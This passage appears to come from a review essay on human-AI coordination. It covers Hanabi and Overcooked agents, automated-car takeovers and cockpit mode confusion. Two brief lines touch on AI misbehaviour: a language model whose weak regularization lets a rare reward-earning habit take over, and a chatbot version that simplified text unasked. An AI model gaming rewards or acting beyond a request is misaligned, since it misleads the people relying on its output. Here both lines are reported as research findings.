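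The direction of travel is purely a convention, because either direction works if both cooks follow it. Other failures had more to do with skill and speed. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program with a simulated person, and it did badly largely because it planned for a partner who moved with perfect efficiency, while people move much more slowly. The scores don't show how much of the loss came from each cause. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the cooks had to act constantly.

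The human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated humans could not do. If so, some of the damage from an unfamiliar convention is temporary, at least where mistakes do little harm and the human gets plenty of practice.

### Training with varied partners

Recording people is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to prepare an AI for unfamiliar partners without it. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) reviews several, including fictitious co-play, an influential method that Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. The programmer trains a number of self-play agents from different random starting points, so that they settle on different conventions, and saves earlier, less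 skilled versions of each. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this fixed pool, aiming for the highest average score across all of them. It cannot rely on any one convention, so it has to watch what its partner does and respond.

The pool therefore covers both unfamiliar conventions and low skill. But every partner in it tries to maximize the game's score, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to *Overcooked* and considered a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this preference and put onions in the same pot, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes giving the training partners hidden preferences so that the agent learns to notice them.

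Random starting points may also produce several agents with similar habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that deliberately seeks differences by rewarding each new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and penalizing it for scoring well with agents already in the pool. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained on the resulting conventions was the only one of four to beat the average of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. This evidence is weak because it comes from one layout and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

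Ahmad and colleagues train an agent to learn a set of skills that depend on how its partner behaves. They report that it outperformed earlier methods, both with simulated partners and with imitations of human players. The advantage may be smaller with people, as Carroll and colleagues found with their method, because people adapt and imitations of them generally do not.

### A weaker-looking partner that people preferred

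Other-play is a training method meant to stop Hanabi agents from relying on arbitrary codes. During training, the game secretly relabels the colours for one player so that, for example, Alice's red is Bob's blue. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" then fails, and the agents abandon it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) applies this idea to any features that the rules treat as interchangeable, although the programmer has to list them in advance.

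In an early test with people, the resulting agent averaged 15.8 points, while a self-play agent averaged 9.2. Both scored about 24 when playing with copies of themselves. The test with people was small and used only two arrangements of the deck. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

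Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, studied whether people liked playing with the other-play agent. They compared it with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules and scores about a point less when each agent plays with a copy of itself. Each of 29 adults played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. About half played with SmartBot first.

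The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and considered it the better Hanabi player. One person, whose hints the other-play agent had ignored, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference in scores, and some participants' totals differed by dozens of points between the two agents. But better results with SmartBot cannot fully explain why people liked it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, and all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

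The 19 participants who considered themselves experts rated the other-play agent lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. SmartBot follows common human conventions, so experts would have found its hints easier to interpret.

Other-play removed only some of the arbitrary codes. Some versions of the agent still used a hint about any colour to mean that the partner should discard the fifth card. This rule survives relabelling because it treats all colours alike, but a human partner would have no reason to guess it.

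### Learning to play without a code

Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to stop an agent from reading arbitrary meanings into its partner's moves. The agent starts with some fixed way of playing, π₀, which is usually random, and learns a better one, π₁. At every turn, it assumes that everyone has followed π₀ so far and will follow π₁ from now on. The value of an action *a* is therefore

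*Q*(*a*) = E[reward now + later rewards under π₁ | past moves came from π₀]

In the pet game, suppose Bob sees the bulb on. If Alice's past moves were random, the pet is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, so guessing earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points on average. Bob does better to decline and take 0.5 points. Alice can foresee this, so she expects signalling to earn the pair only 0.5 points. Ending the game earns 1, and removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5. Alice therefore removes the barrier, as does every separately trained Alice.

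The two assumptions have to differ because if Alice expected Bob to act randomly in the future as well, showing Bob the pet would be pointless, and Alice would end the game for 1 point. Off-belief learning lets Alice expect Bob to respond sensibly to facts without expecting Bob to know a code.

Hanabi has too many possible hands to calculate these values exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate what cards a player might be holding if all past moves had come from π₀. During training, the program draws a possible hand from these estimates, simulates the partner's response to a move, and uses the result to improve π₁.

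An agent trained this way uses hints only for the facts they state. The programmer can repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀ to get a second-level agent, which assumes that earlier moves were sensible. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the second-level agent infers that the partner has seen a problem. Each further level adds another step of inference. Hu and colleagues prove that, in theory, each level leads to a single policy, so agents trained separately should interpret one another's moves correctly.

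The table shows average Hanabi scores. The human imitator is a network trained on games from an online platform.

| Agent | With its own copy | With a separately trained agent | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

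The SAD agents had a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, agents that use no conventions score about three points lower with a familiar partner, and adding a few levels of orderly inference recovers nearly all of that loss. Within their own teams, the level-four agent is as strong as the other-play agent, and it scores almost twice as much with the human imitator. Here the AI can play in a way that others can follow and lose almost no strength, whereas agents in the chess experiments gave up a lot of solo strength to suit a weaker partner.

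### Newer studies with people

People liked these agents too, which matters because the human imitator could have been misleading. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play four games with one Hanabi agent and four with another, with the first game of each set as practice. The study used eight agents, including one that moved at random. After each set, participants rated their partner's teamwork on six statements about qualities such as trust and predictability.

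Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, and they scored better with people than the other-play agent did. One of them, the level-four agent, also had the highest score of the eight agents when paired with a copy of itself. So people had no general objection to learned agents or to very strong ones.

The other-play agent and Any-Play, which trains in a way similar to fictitious co-play, did best when paired with a wide range of other AI agents, but people gave both low ratings for teamwork. At least in Hanabi, how well an agent works with many kinds of AI is evidently a poor guide to how well it works with people, perhaps because none of those AI partners behaves much like a person.

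Unlike in 2021, people rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally. This may be because the 2021 group had a larger share of experienced players, who were the ones who disliked the other-play agent.

The 2025 study also suggests that opacity was only part of what annoyed people. Participants could press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable. Of the AI card plays they flagged, 43% were of a card already known to be unplayable, and people may have been right to object to many of these. Excluding the random agent, the team's score was only weakly correlated with the teamwork rating (r = 0.20), so a few moves that look foolish may hurt people's opinion of an AI more than they hurt the team's score.

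In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. On a six-point scale of how cooperative each partner seemed, the students gave the person 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

This looks like a return to the 2021 pattern, but the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one. Agents trained with a single partner often make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else, so this one probably played poorly with the students as well as puzzling them. The students also learned whether each partner was human or artificial before giving their ratings, which may have favoured the human. A bad partner was still useful to Attig and colleagues, who mainly wanted to check that their questionnaire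 could distinguish good partners from bad ones.

The same paper includes a study in which 182 people used four versions of a language-model chatbot to correct factual errors in encyclopedia articles. One version also simplified the text without being asked, and another failed to help with the errors at all. The versions differed in what the AI was trying or able to do, so the study does not test unfamiliar conventions.

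### Search that stays close to human play

Off-belief learning avoids strange conventions, but it does not teach an AI the ones that people actually use. Human-regularized search does, by combining a model of human play with a search for good moves. The AI chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

*h*(*a*) × exp(*v*(*a*)/λ)

Here *h*(*a*) is the probability that a human would choose action *a*, *v*(*a*) is the action's estimated value, and λ sets how strongly the AI keeps to human habits. The rule maximizes expected value minus a penalty, which is λ times a standard measure of how far the AI's choices depart from human ones.

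Suppose only two moves are worth considering. An unusual move has a value of 1.0, but a human would play it 1% of the time. A familiar move has a value of 0.8, and a human would play it half the time. When λ is 0.1, the unusual move gets a weight of 0.01 × *e*¹⁰, or about 220, and the familiar one gets 0.5 × *e*⁸, or about 1,490, so the AI picks the familiar move about 87% of the time. When λ is 0.02, the unusual move has about 440 times the weight of the familiar one, so the AI almost always picks the unusual move.

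A move that people play 50 times less often than another must be better by λ × ln 50 for the AI to be equally likely to choose it. That is 0.39 when λ is 0.1 and 0.08 when λ is 0.02. The AI can still surprise its partner, but only when the gain is large enough. Its estimates of the moves' values also have to be realistic, because an AI that assumes its partner will understand an unusual move may overrate that move.

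The board game Diplomacy shows what the human data adds. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and reveal their orders simultaneously. A player often needs a rival's support to make progress. Most of this research uses a version in which players cannot talk, so they have to judge one another's intentions from their orders.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, which is purely competitive. In the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human data. Through self-play, the agent had learned a coherent way to play that differed from how people play.

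Imitating people has the opposite weakness, because a good imitation also copies their mistakes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search in Diplomacy. The resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then built human regularization into self-play training itself, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

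This does not prove that Diplodocus was a good partner, because Diplomacy players are also opponents, and a model of human habits helps an AI exploit people as well as cooperate with them. The best chess agent likewise gained partly by setting traps. In Hanabi, which has no opponents, a human-regularized agent also reportedly achieved some of the best scores with people, but Siu and colleagues could not include it in their 2025 comparison because its developers had not released it. They also warn that an AI trained on games between people may not learn what happens when a human loses trust in it and stops trying.

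Developers often apply the same formula to language models, with *h* as the probability that the original model, trained largely on human writing, would give a particular response. This keeps the new model close to ways of communicating that people already understand. But if λ is too small, a rare habit that earns slightly higher rewards can take over, as the unusual move does in the example.

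## Why drivers struggle to take over from automation that works well

People who play Hanabi with an AI may misread its hints, but they are paying attention to the game. A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have had nothing to do for half an hour and be looking at a phone. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this kind of handover, mostly in driving simulators.

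Most of them use the levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary, with or without a warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car watches the road itself. The driver may read or watch a film, but must resume driving after a takeover request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety without a driver's help, but only works in certain conditions, such as on particular roads. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can. The levels describe how the car and driver divide the work, not how well the car drives, so a Level 3 car may drive worse than a Level 2 car.

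### From the signal to steady driving

A takeover begins when the driver hears, sees or feels the signal. The driver then has to look up, work out what is happening on the road and decide what to do. Anyone holding a phone must put it down and get their hands and feet to the controls. The driver then starts to control the car, usually by turning the wheel or pressing the brake, but does not steer as steadily as usual until some time later.

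Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first act of control. Researchers often define this act as a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. This makes takeover time easy to measure, but a driver can turn the wheel two degrees without knowing what is in the next lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites evidence that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in very different situations, perhaps because they do it by reflex.

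In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed how 37 experienced drivers drove after automation switched off. They used a simulator that moves like a car, on a motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. The automation switched off after six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more.

For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. Then they made a great many, and the car wandered in its lane. Their steering and lane position settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in the 2.7 seconds that drivers typically take to make their first move, and about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

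Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regained control better when the automation switched off at a fixed time, although the difference in lane-keeping was not statistically significant. They attributed this to predictability, but the other system also handed over at the worst moments, just after detecting that the driver had looked away. Both drives used automation most of the time, so the experiment cannot show how much steadier the same people would have been driving manually throughout.

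Drivers' attention is slow to return in real cars as well. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), participants rode in cars on a test track and on public roads while a person secretly did the work of the automation. All of them responded to the takeover requests, but for up to 15 seconds afterwards they looked at the road ahead less than people do in ordinary driving.

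### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) published the largest analysis of takeover time, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a handheld device. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause and effect, because little else differs between the conditions. Second, they looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses more data but may confuse the effect of one factor with that of another. Third, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison and estimated the effect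 of each factor while holding the others constant.

The table gives results from the first method.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
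| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 seconds |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

All three methods showed that drivers take longer to regain control when they are holding a device or looking at another task, and when the situation is less urgent. Age had no consistent effect.

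Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, mostly by choice. People took 0.87 seconds on average when they had to brake for a red stop sign, but 19.8 seconds when another experiment gave them a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should not treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself.

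Because practice shortens takeover times, the average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for ordinary use. Most of the studies tested each person under more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the person's first. A car owner who has not had a takeover request for months may respond more like a beginner. The averages also exclude people who never responded.

Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to increase the variation between drivers. Across 397 of the results, the mean and the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. This matters because a few drivers always take much longer than the rest. Suppose takeover times have a typical skewed (log-normal) distribution, with a mean of two seconds and a standard deviation of one second. The slowest 1% of drivers will need more than 5.4 seconds. If using a phone doubles both figures, the average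 driver needs two more seconds, but the slowest 1% now need more than 10.7 seconds. If only the average had doubled, that threshold would be about 6.9 seconds.

If the average takeover time rises by two seconds and a designer adds just two seconds to the time budget, the slowest drivers will therefore be worse off than before. Even the standard deviation is a poor guide to the rarest cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

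Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers with no emergency, such as leaving a motorway as planned. They had 26 drivers in a simulator either monitor the car or read a newspaper, then asked them to resume control. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. But if the automation had switched off after ten seconds, no one would have been controlling their cars, whatever their reason for waiting.

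### How much time the car should allow

Carmakers would find it hard to choose one time budget that suits every driver. Experiments often use seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, cite evidence that drivers given seven seconds still have a poor grasp of the situation. The studies they list recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the time drivers need depends on their speed. In one experiment, seven seconds was about right at 100 to 130 km/h but unnecessarily long at 80 km/h.

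Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive time budget, which the car would calculate as

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has left to deal with the problem after the first act of control. Liang and colleagues estimated how long it should be by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies had recommended. The buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so drivers seem to need most of the time budget after their first act of control.

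The six-second figure is less certain than it appears. In eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. Researchers who compare four seconds with seven and recommend seven have not shown whether ten would be better.

Liang and colleagues also hypothesize that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, but they have not fitted this curve to data. The improvement is well supported. The decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, although a driver who sees nothing wrong may also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Preferences also vary, and in one study elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

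An adaptive system has to predict how long the driver will need to take over. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can detect whether the driver's hands and feet are ready, and cameras can track the driver's eyes, though less reliably in poor light or when the view is blocked. The system could then give a driver who is holding a phone a few more seconds of warning than one who is watching the road.

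But it cannot give the driver more time than the car has. At 130 km/h, giving the driver 8.65 seconds requires the car to detect a problem more than 300 metres ahead. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, even a perfect prediction of the driver's takeover time does not help. Messages from other vehicles and better sensors would allow earlier warnings. A car can also gain time by slowing down as soon as it asks the driver to take over.

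A newer review casts further doubt on takeover time as a measure of safety. NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, reports that Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis analysed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration and braking, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This does not mean that drivers should respond more slowly, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people often respond fastest when the danger is closest.

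The two analyses disagree on some causes. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 37% longer for urgent requests and about 11% shorter with each step up in traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times were shorter for urgent requests and longer in heavier traffic. Heavy traffic might make drivers more alert, or it might give them more to check before they move. Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence on urgency, because their result also holds within experiments that compare long and short time budgets.

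### Whether better automation makes takeovers worse

Automation can be better by doing more of the task or by doing the same task more reliably. Most experiments outside driving have tested the first. The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The meta-analysis ranked systems by how much they did for the operator, from only filtering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

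The meta-analysis used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When the automation worked, people with more of it generally did better (average τ = 0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation generally did worse (τ = −0.34, from nine experiments). They also tended to be less aware of the situation, though the results were inconsistent across experiments.

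The harm seemed greatest when the automation went beyond interpreting information and began to choose actions. Six experiments compared these two kinds of system. The average τ for performance after a breakdown was large, at −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured that performance. The resulting advice, to keep people involved in choosing actions, is plausible but rests on little evidence.

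Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the same trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the trade-off. Until someone settles the dispute, the trade-off is better established for novices doing simple tasks than for professionals.

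Driving studies support the meta-analysis, but less clearly. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a typical takeover takes 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2. The extra half second is unsurprising, because drivers at Level 3 may stop watching the road. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, drivers using Level 2 automation began to avoid hazards later and came closer to a collision than in manual driving. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies had mixed findings about how hard drivers have to concentrate during partial automation and how often they look away from the road.

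Looking at the road is not enough to ensure that drivers take over in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who had to supervise a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes without trouble, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers in this situation, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

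Victor and colleagues had told drivers about the system's limits and that they had to supervise it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

Pipkorn's thesis includes a closer analysis of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed were generally slower at every stage of their response, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Every driver who crashed had high trust in the car. The researchers did not assign trust levels, so drivers with high trust may also have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits Victor and colleagues' explanation.

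Crashes on public roads show a similar pattern. Pipkorn notes that lack of driver engagement was a common factor in US investigators' reports on crashes with assisted driving systems, and that some drivers had their hands off the wheel for long periods. When the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it also described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

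None of this proves that a more reliable car causes more crashes. Every driver in Victor and colleagues' experiments had a highly reliable car, and the experiments didn't compare it with a less reliable one. Fewer errors can also make up for weaker checking, as with the programmer who skimmed a better agent's code.

If drivers fail to avoid 28% of the obstacles a car leaves to them, a more reliable car could raise that to at most 100%, which is about 3.6 times as many crashes per obstacle. Crashes would therefore fall if the more reliable car left drivers fewer than 28% as many obstacles, even if they never intervened. The danger is greater where drivers start out as good safeguards. If they fail only 1% of the time, a car that needs help a tenth as often will cause more crashes once drivers fail more than 10% of the time. This assumes that the remaining obstacles are no more dangerous and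 that people do not start using the automation on harder roads.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from giving the car a bigger role. Pipkorn tested drivers with the same kind of obstacle after a period of automated driving that they did not have to supervise. This time the car issued a takeover request before the obstacle appeared, and nobody crashed. These drivers did better than those who had to supervise the car because the request made it clear that they had to drive. This benefit depends on the car detecting that it needs help, since a Level 3 car that failed to detect the obstacle would have issued no request.

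These experiments therefore support Bainbridge's old worry about monitoring, but they do not show that people cannot keep up with superhuman driving. Any alert driver can steer round a stationary car. The drivers who hit it had the wrong expectations, and most of the delays in other studies come from lost attention or too little time. To test the effect of greater skill, researchers would need a car that drove into situations only an exceptional driver could handle, then handed control to someone who was fully alert and had been watching all along.

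### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage the same near-collision for every participant. Soares, Lobo and colleagues note in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021) that some of these situations would be impossible to test on real roads. But people in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may take more risks or respond less urgently. Many simulators also lack realistic motion, which drivers use to judge how the car is responding.

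Pipkorn's experiments suggest that simulators may exaggerate how much automated driving impairs takeovers. After automated driving on a test track, drivers drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder than usual, but they did not show the long delays and poor evasive manoeuvres that earlier simulator studies had found. This may be partly because they received the takeover request earlier, before the hazard came into view. Pipkorn changed the setting and the timing together, so the results cannot separate their effects.

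Simulator studies could also understate the harm, because a session of an hour or two can't reproduce the effect of commuting for a year without a takeover request. Drivers in an experiment also know that someone is watching and may suspect that something is about to happen. Test-track studies have the same weaknesses, although 30 uneventful minutes were enough to mislead more than a quarter of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study.

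Simulators are more reliable for comparisons than for exact times. If using a phone makes people slower to take over in a simulator, it probably does so on the road too, but the number of seconds may differ. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers testing automated cars. That is less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' data, but the drivers were probably trained testers who were waiting for something to go wrong.

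### Rules for a driver who does not respond

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It first limited them to 60 km/h and later allowed up to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz launched a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". While the car waits for the driver to respond, it must keep driving and monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver does not respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, as Pipkorn notes. The regulation calls this a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting it, unless there is a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

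When the car can predict where it will have to hand over, such as at the end of a motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 360 metres during a ten-second wait and another 160 while braking, so the demand would have to come at least 520 metres ahead. For a sudden hazard there may be no time to wait for the driver, and the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

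Drivers take over in far less than ten seconds on average, but some in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than 20 seconds. Under the regulation, the car would already be stopping by the time a driver that slow took over. Stopping is safer than continuing with nobody in control, but a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

The rule helps less when a driver responds quickly but badly. If a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds, the car is no longer responsible for steering, even though the drivers Merat and colleagues studied needed more than half a minute to steer steadily. The car could share the steering during that time, or keep monitoring for hazards and brake if the driver missed one. At Level 2, the driver may get no request to take over. Victor and colleagues therefore want carmakers either to build cars that do not rely on the driver or to make it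 unmistakable that the driver is still driving.

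## Aircraft automation that hides its mode or its effort

The drivers who hit an obstacle in Victor and colleagues' experiments could see the danger and wrongly expected the car to deal with it. Airline pilots face a further difficulty because they may not know what the automation is doing, or how much correction it is applying to keep the aircraft steady, even when they are watching the instruments.

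An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route, can direct both. Each has several modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed rate, and the same knob may do different things in different modes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites a Boeing estimate of about 25 modes on a typical airliner.

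Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator believes it is in. It often leads to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect.

### Two machines that fall out of step

One way to analyse mode confusion is to treat the pilot's understanding as a second machine that runs alongside the real one. Both start in the same state and receive the same events. The table shows how the two machines can diverge during a climb to 5,000 feet. It simplifies an incident on an MD-88 airliner that the computer scientist John Rushby analysed.

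| Event | What the aircraft does next | What the pilot expects next |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects 5,000 feet and a rate of climb | Climbs, ready to level off at 5,000 feet | The same |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Starts to level off | The same |
| Pilot turns a wheel to adjust the rate of climb | Goes back to climbing, with no altitude to stop at | Climbs at the new rate, then levels off |
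| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Keeps climbing | Levels off |

A few seconds earlier, turning the wheel would only have changed the rate of climb. Once the aircraft had started to level off, the same movement also cancelled the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet.

Around 2000, Rushby turned this comparison into a formal check. Let *m* be the aircraft's real state, *u* the state the pilot has in mind and *e* an event. The next states are

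*m*′ = *M*(*m*, *e*) and *u*′ = *U*(*u*, *e*)

where *M* describes the automation and *U* the pilot's understanding of it. A program called a model checker starts from a matching pair and follows every possible sequence of events. It looks for any pair in which the pilot expects one thing and the aircraft will do another. An autopilot with 12 on-off settings has up to 4,096 states. If the pilot's understanding has six, there are up to 24,576 pairs, which a computer can search easily and a person cannot. Rushby's checker found the sequence that had caught out the MD-88 crew.

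Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar method that also accounts for the display and the user's task. Pilots need to distinguish between an autopilot's internal states only when the difference matters for their task. The method checks for cases where the display and the pilot's training would suggest the wrong mode, mode changes that the pilot's model leaves out, and mode changes that the model includes but the machine will not make.

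Some designs fail such a check even if the user understands them perfectly. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a rainy night when Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour, later pressed the accelerator to go at 60, and after some 10 miles had forgotten about the cruise control. On an exit ramp, Degani lifted off the accelerator and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car sped into a junction, which was luckily empty.

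The car's switches were in the same position whether the cruise control had a stored speed to return to or was merely switched on, so nobody could tell from the controls whether the car would return to a stored speed. In general, if two states look the same to the user, the same action should have the same result in both, as far as it matters for the task; otherwise the user has to rely on memory.

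According to Rosenkrans, a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins reported in 2003 that they had used model checking and mathematical proof on a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. They had analysed only part of the model, but found hidden modes, ignored pilot inputs, and actions with unintended side effects.

Formal checks can find such faults before anyone flies the aircraft, but they depend on the designer's assumptions about what pilots believe, and pilots vary a great deal. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by aircraft automation. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86% across the five cases. A design could therefore pass a check that assumes a well-informed pilot and still confuse most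 of the pilots who fly it.

### What pilots did not know or notice

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, carried out the best-known studies of how well pilots understand cockpit automation. For one of the studies in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

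In 38 reports, pilots described trouble with how the system calculates and follows a vertical path. Some could not picture the planned descent, so they could not tell whether the aircraft was following it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. For example, if a pilot selected too steep a climb, the system could switch modes to protect the aircraft's speed, sharply changing the rate of climb.

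People who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of problem than to how common they were. Sarter and Woods therefore built these problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the twenty pilots who took part, fourteen had flown the 737-300 on airline routes and six were finishing their training on it.

Few of them had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most had difficulty with less common ones. When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on, 16 of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. If left on at that speed, the autothrottle would push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Seven pilots did not know any way to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and only three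 could name all three ways.

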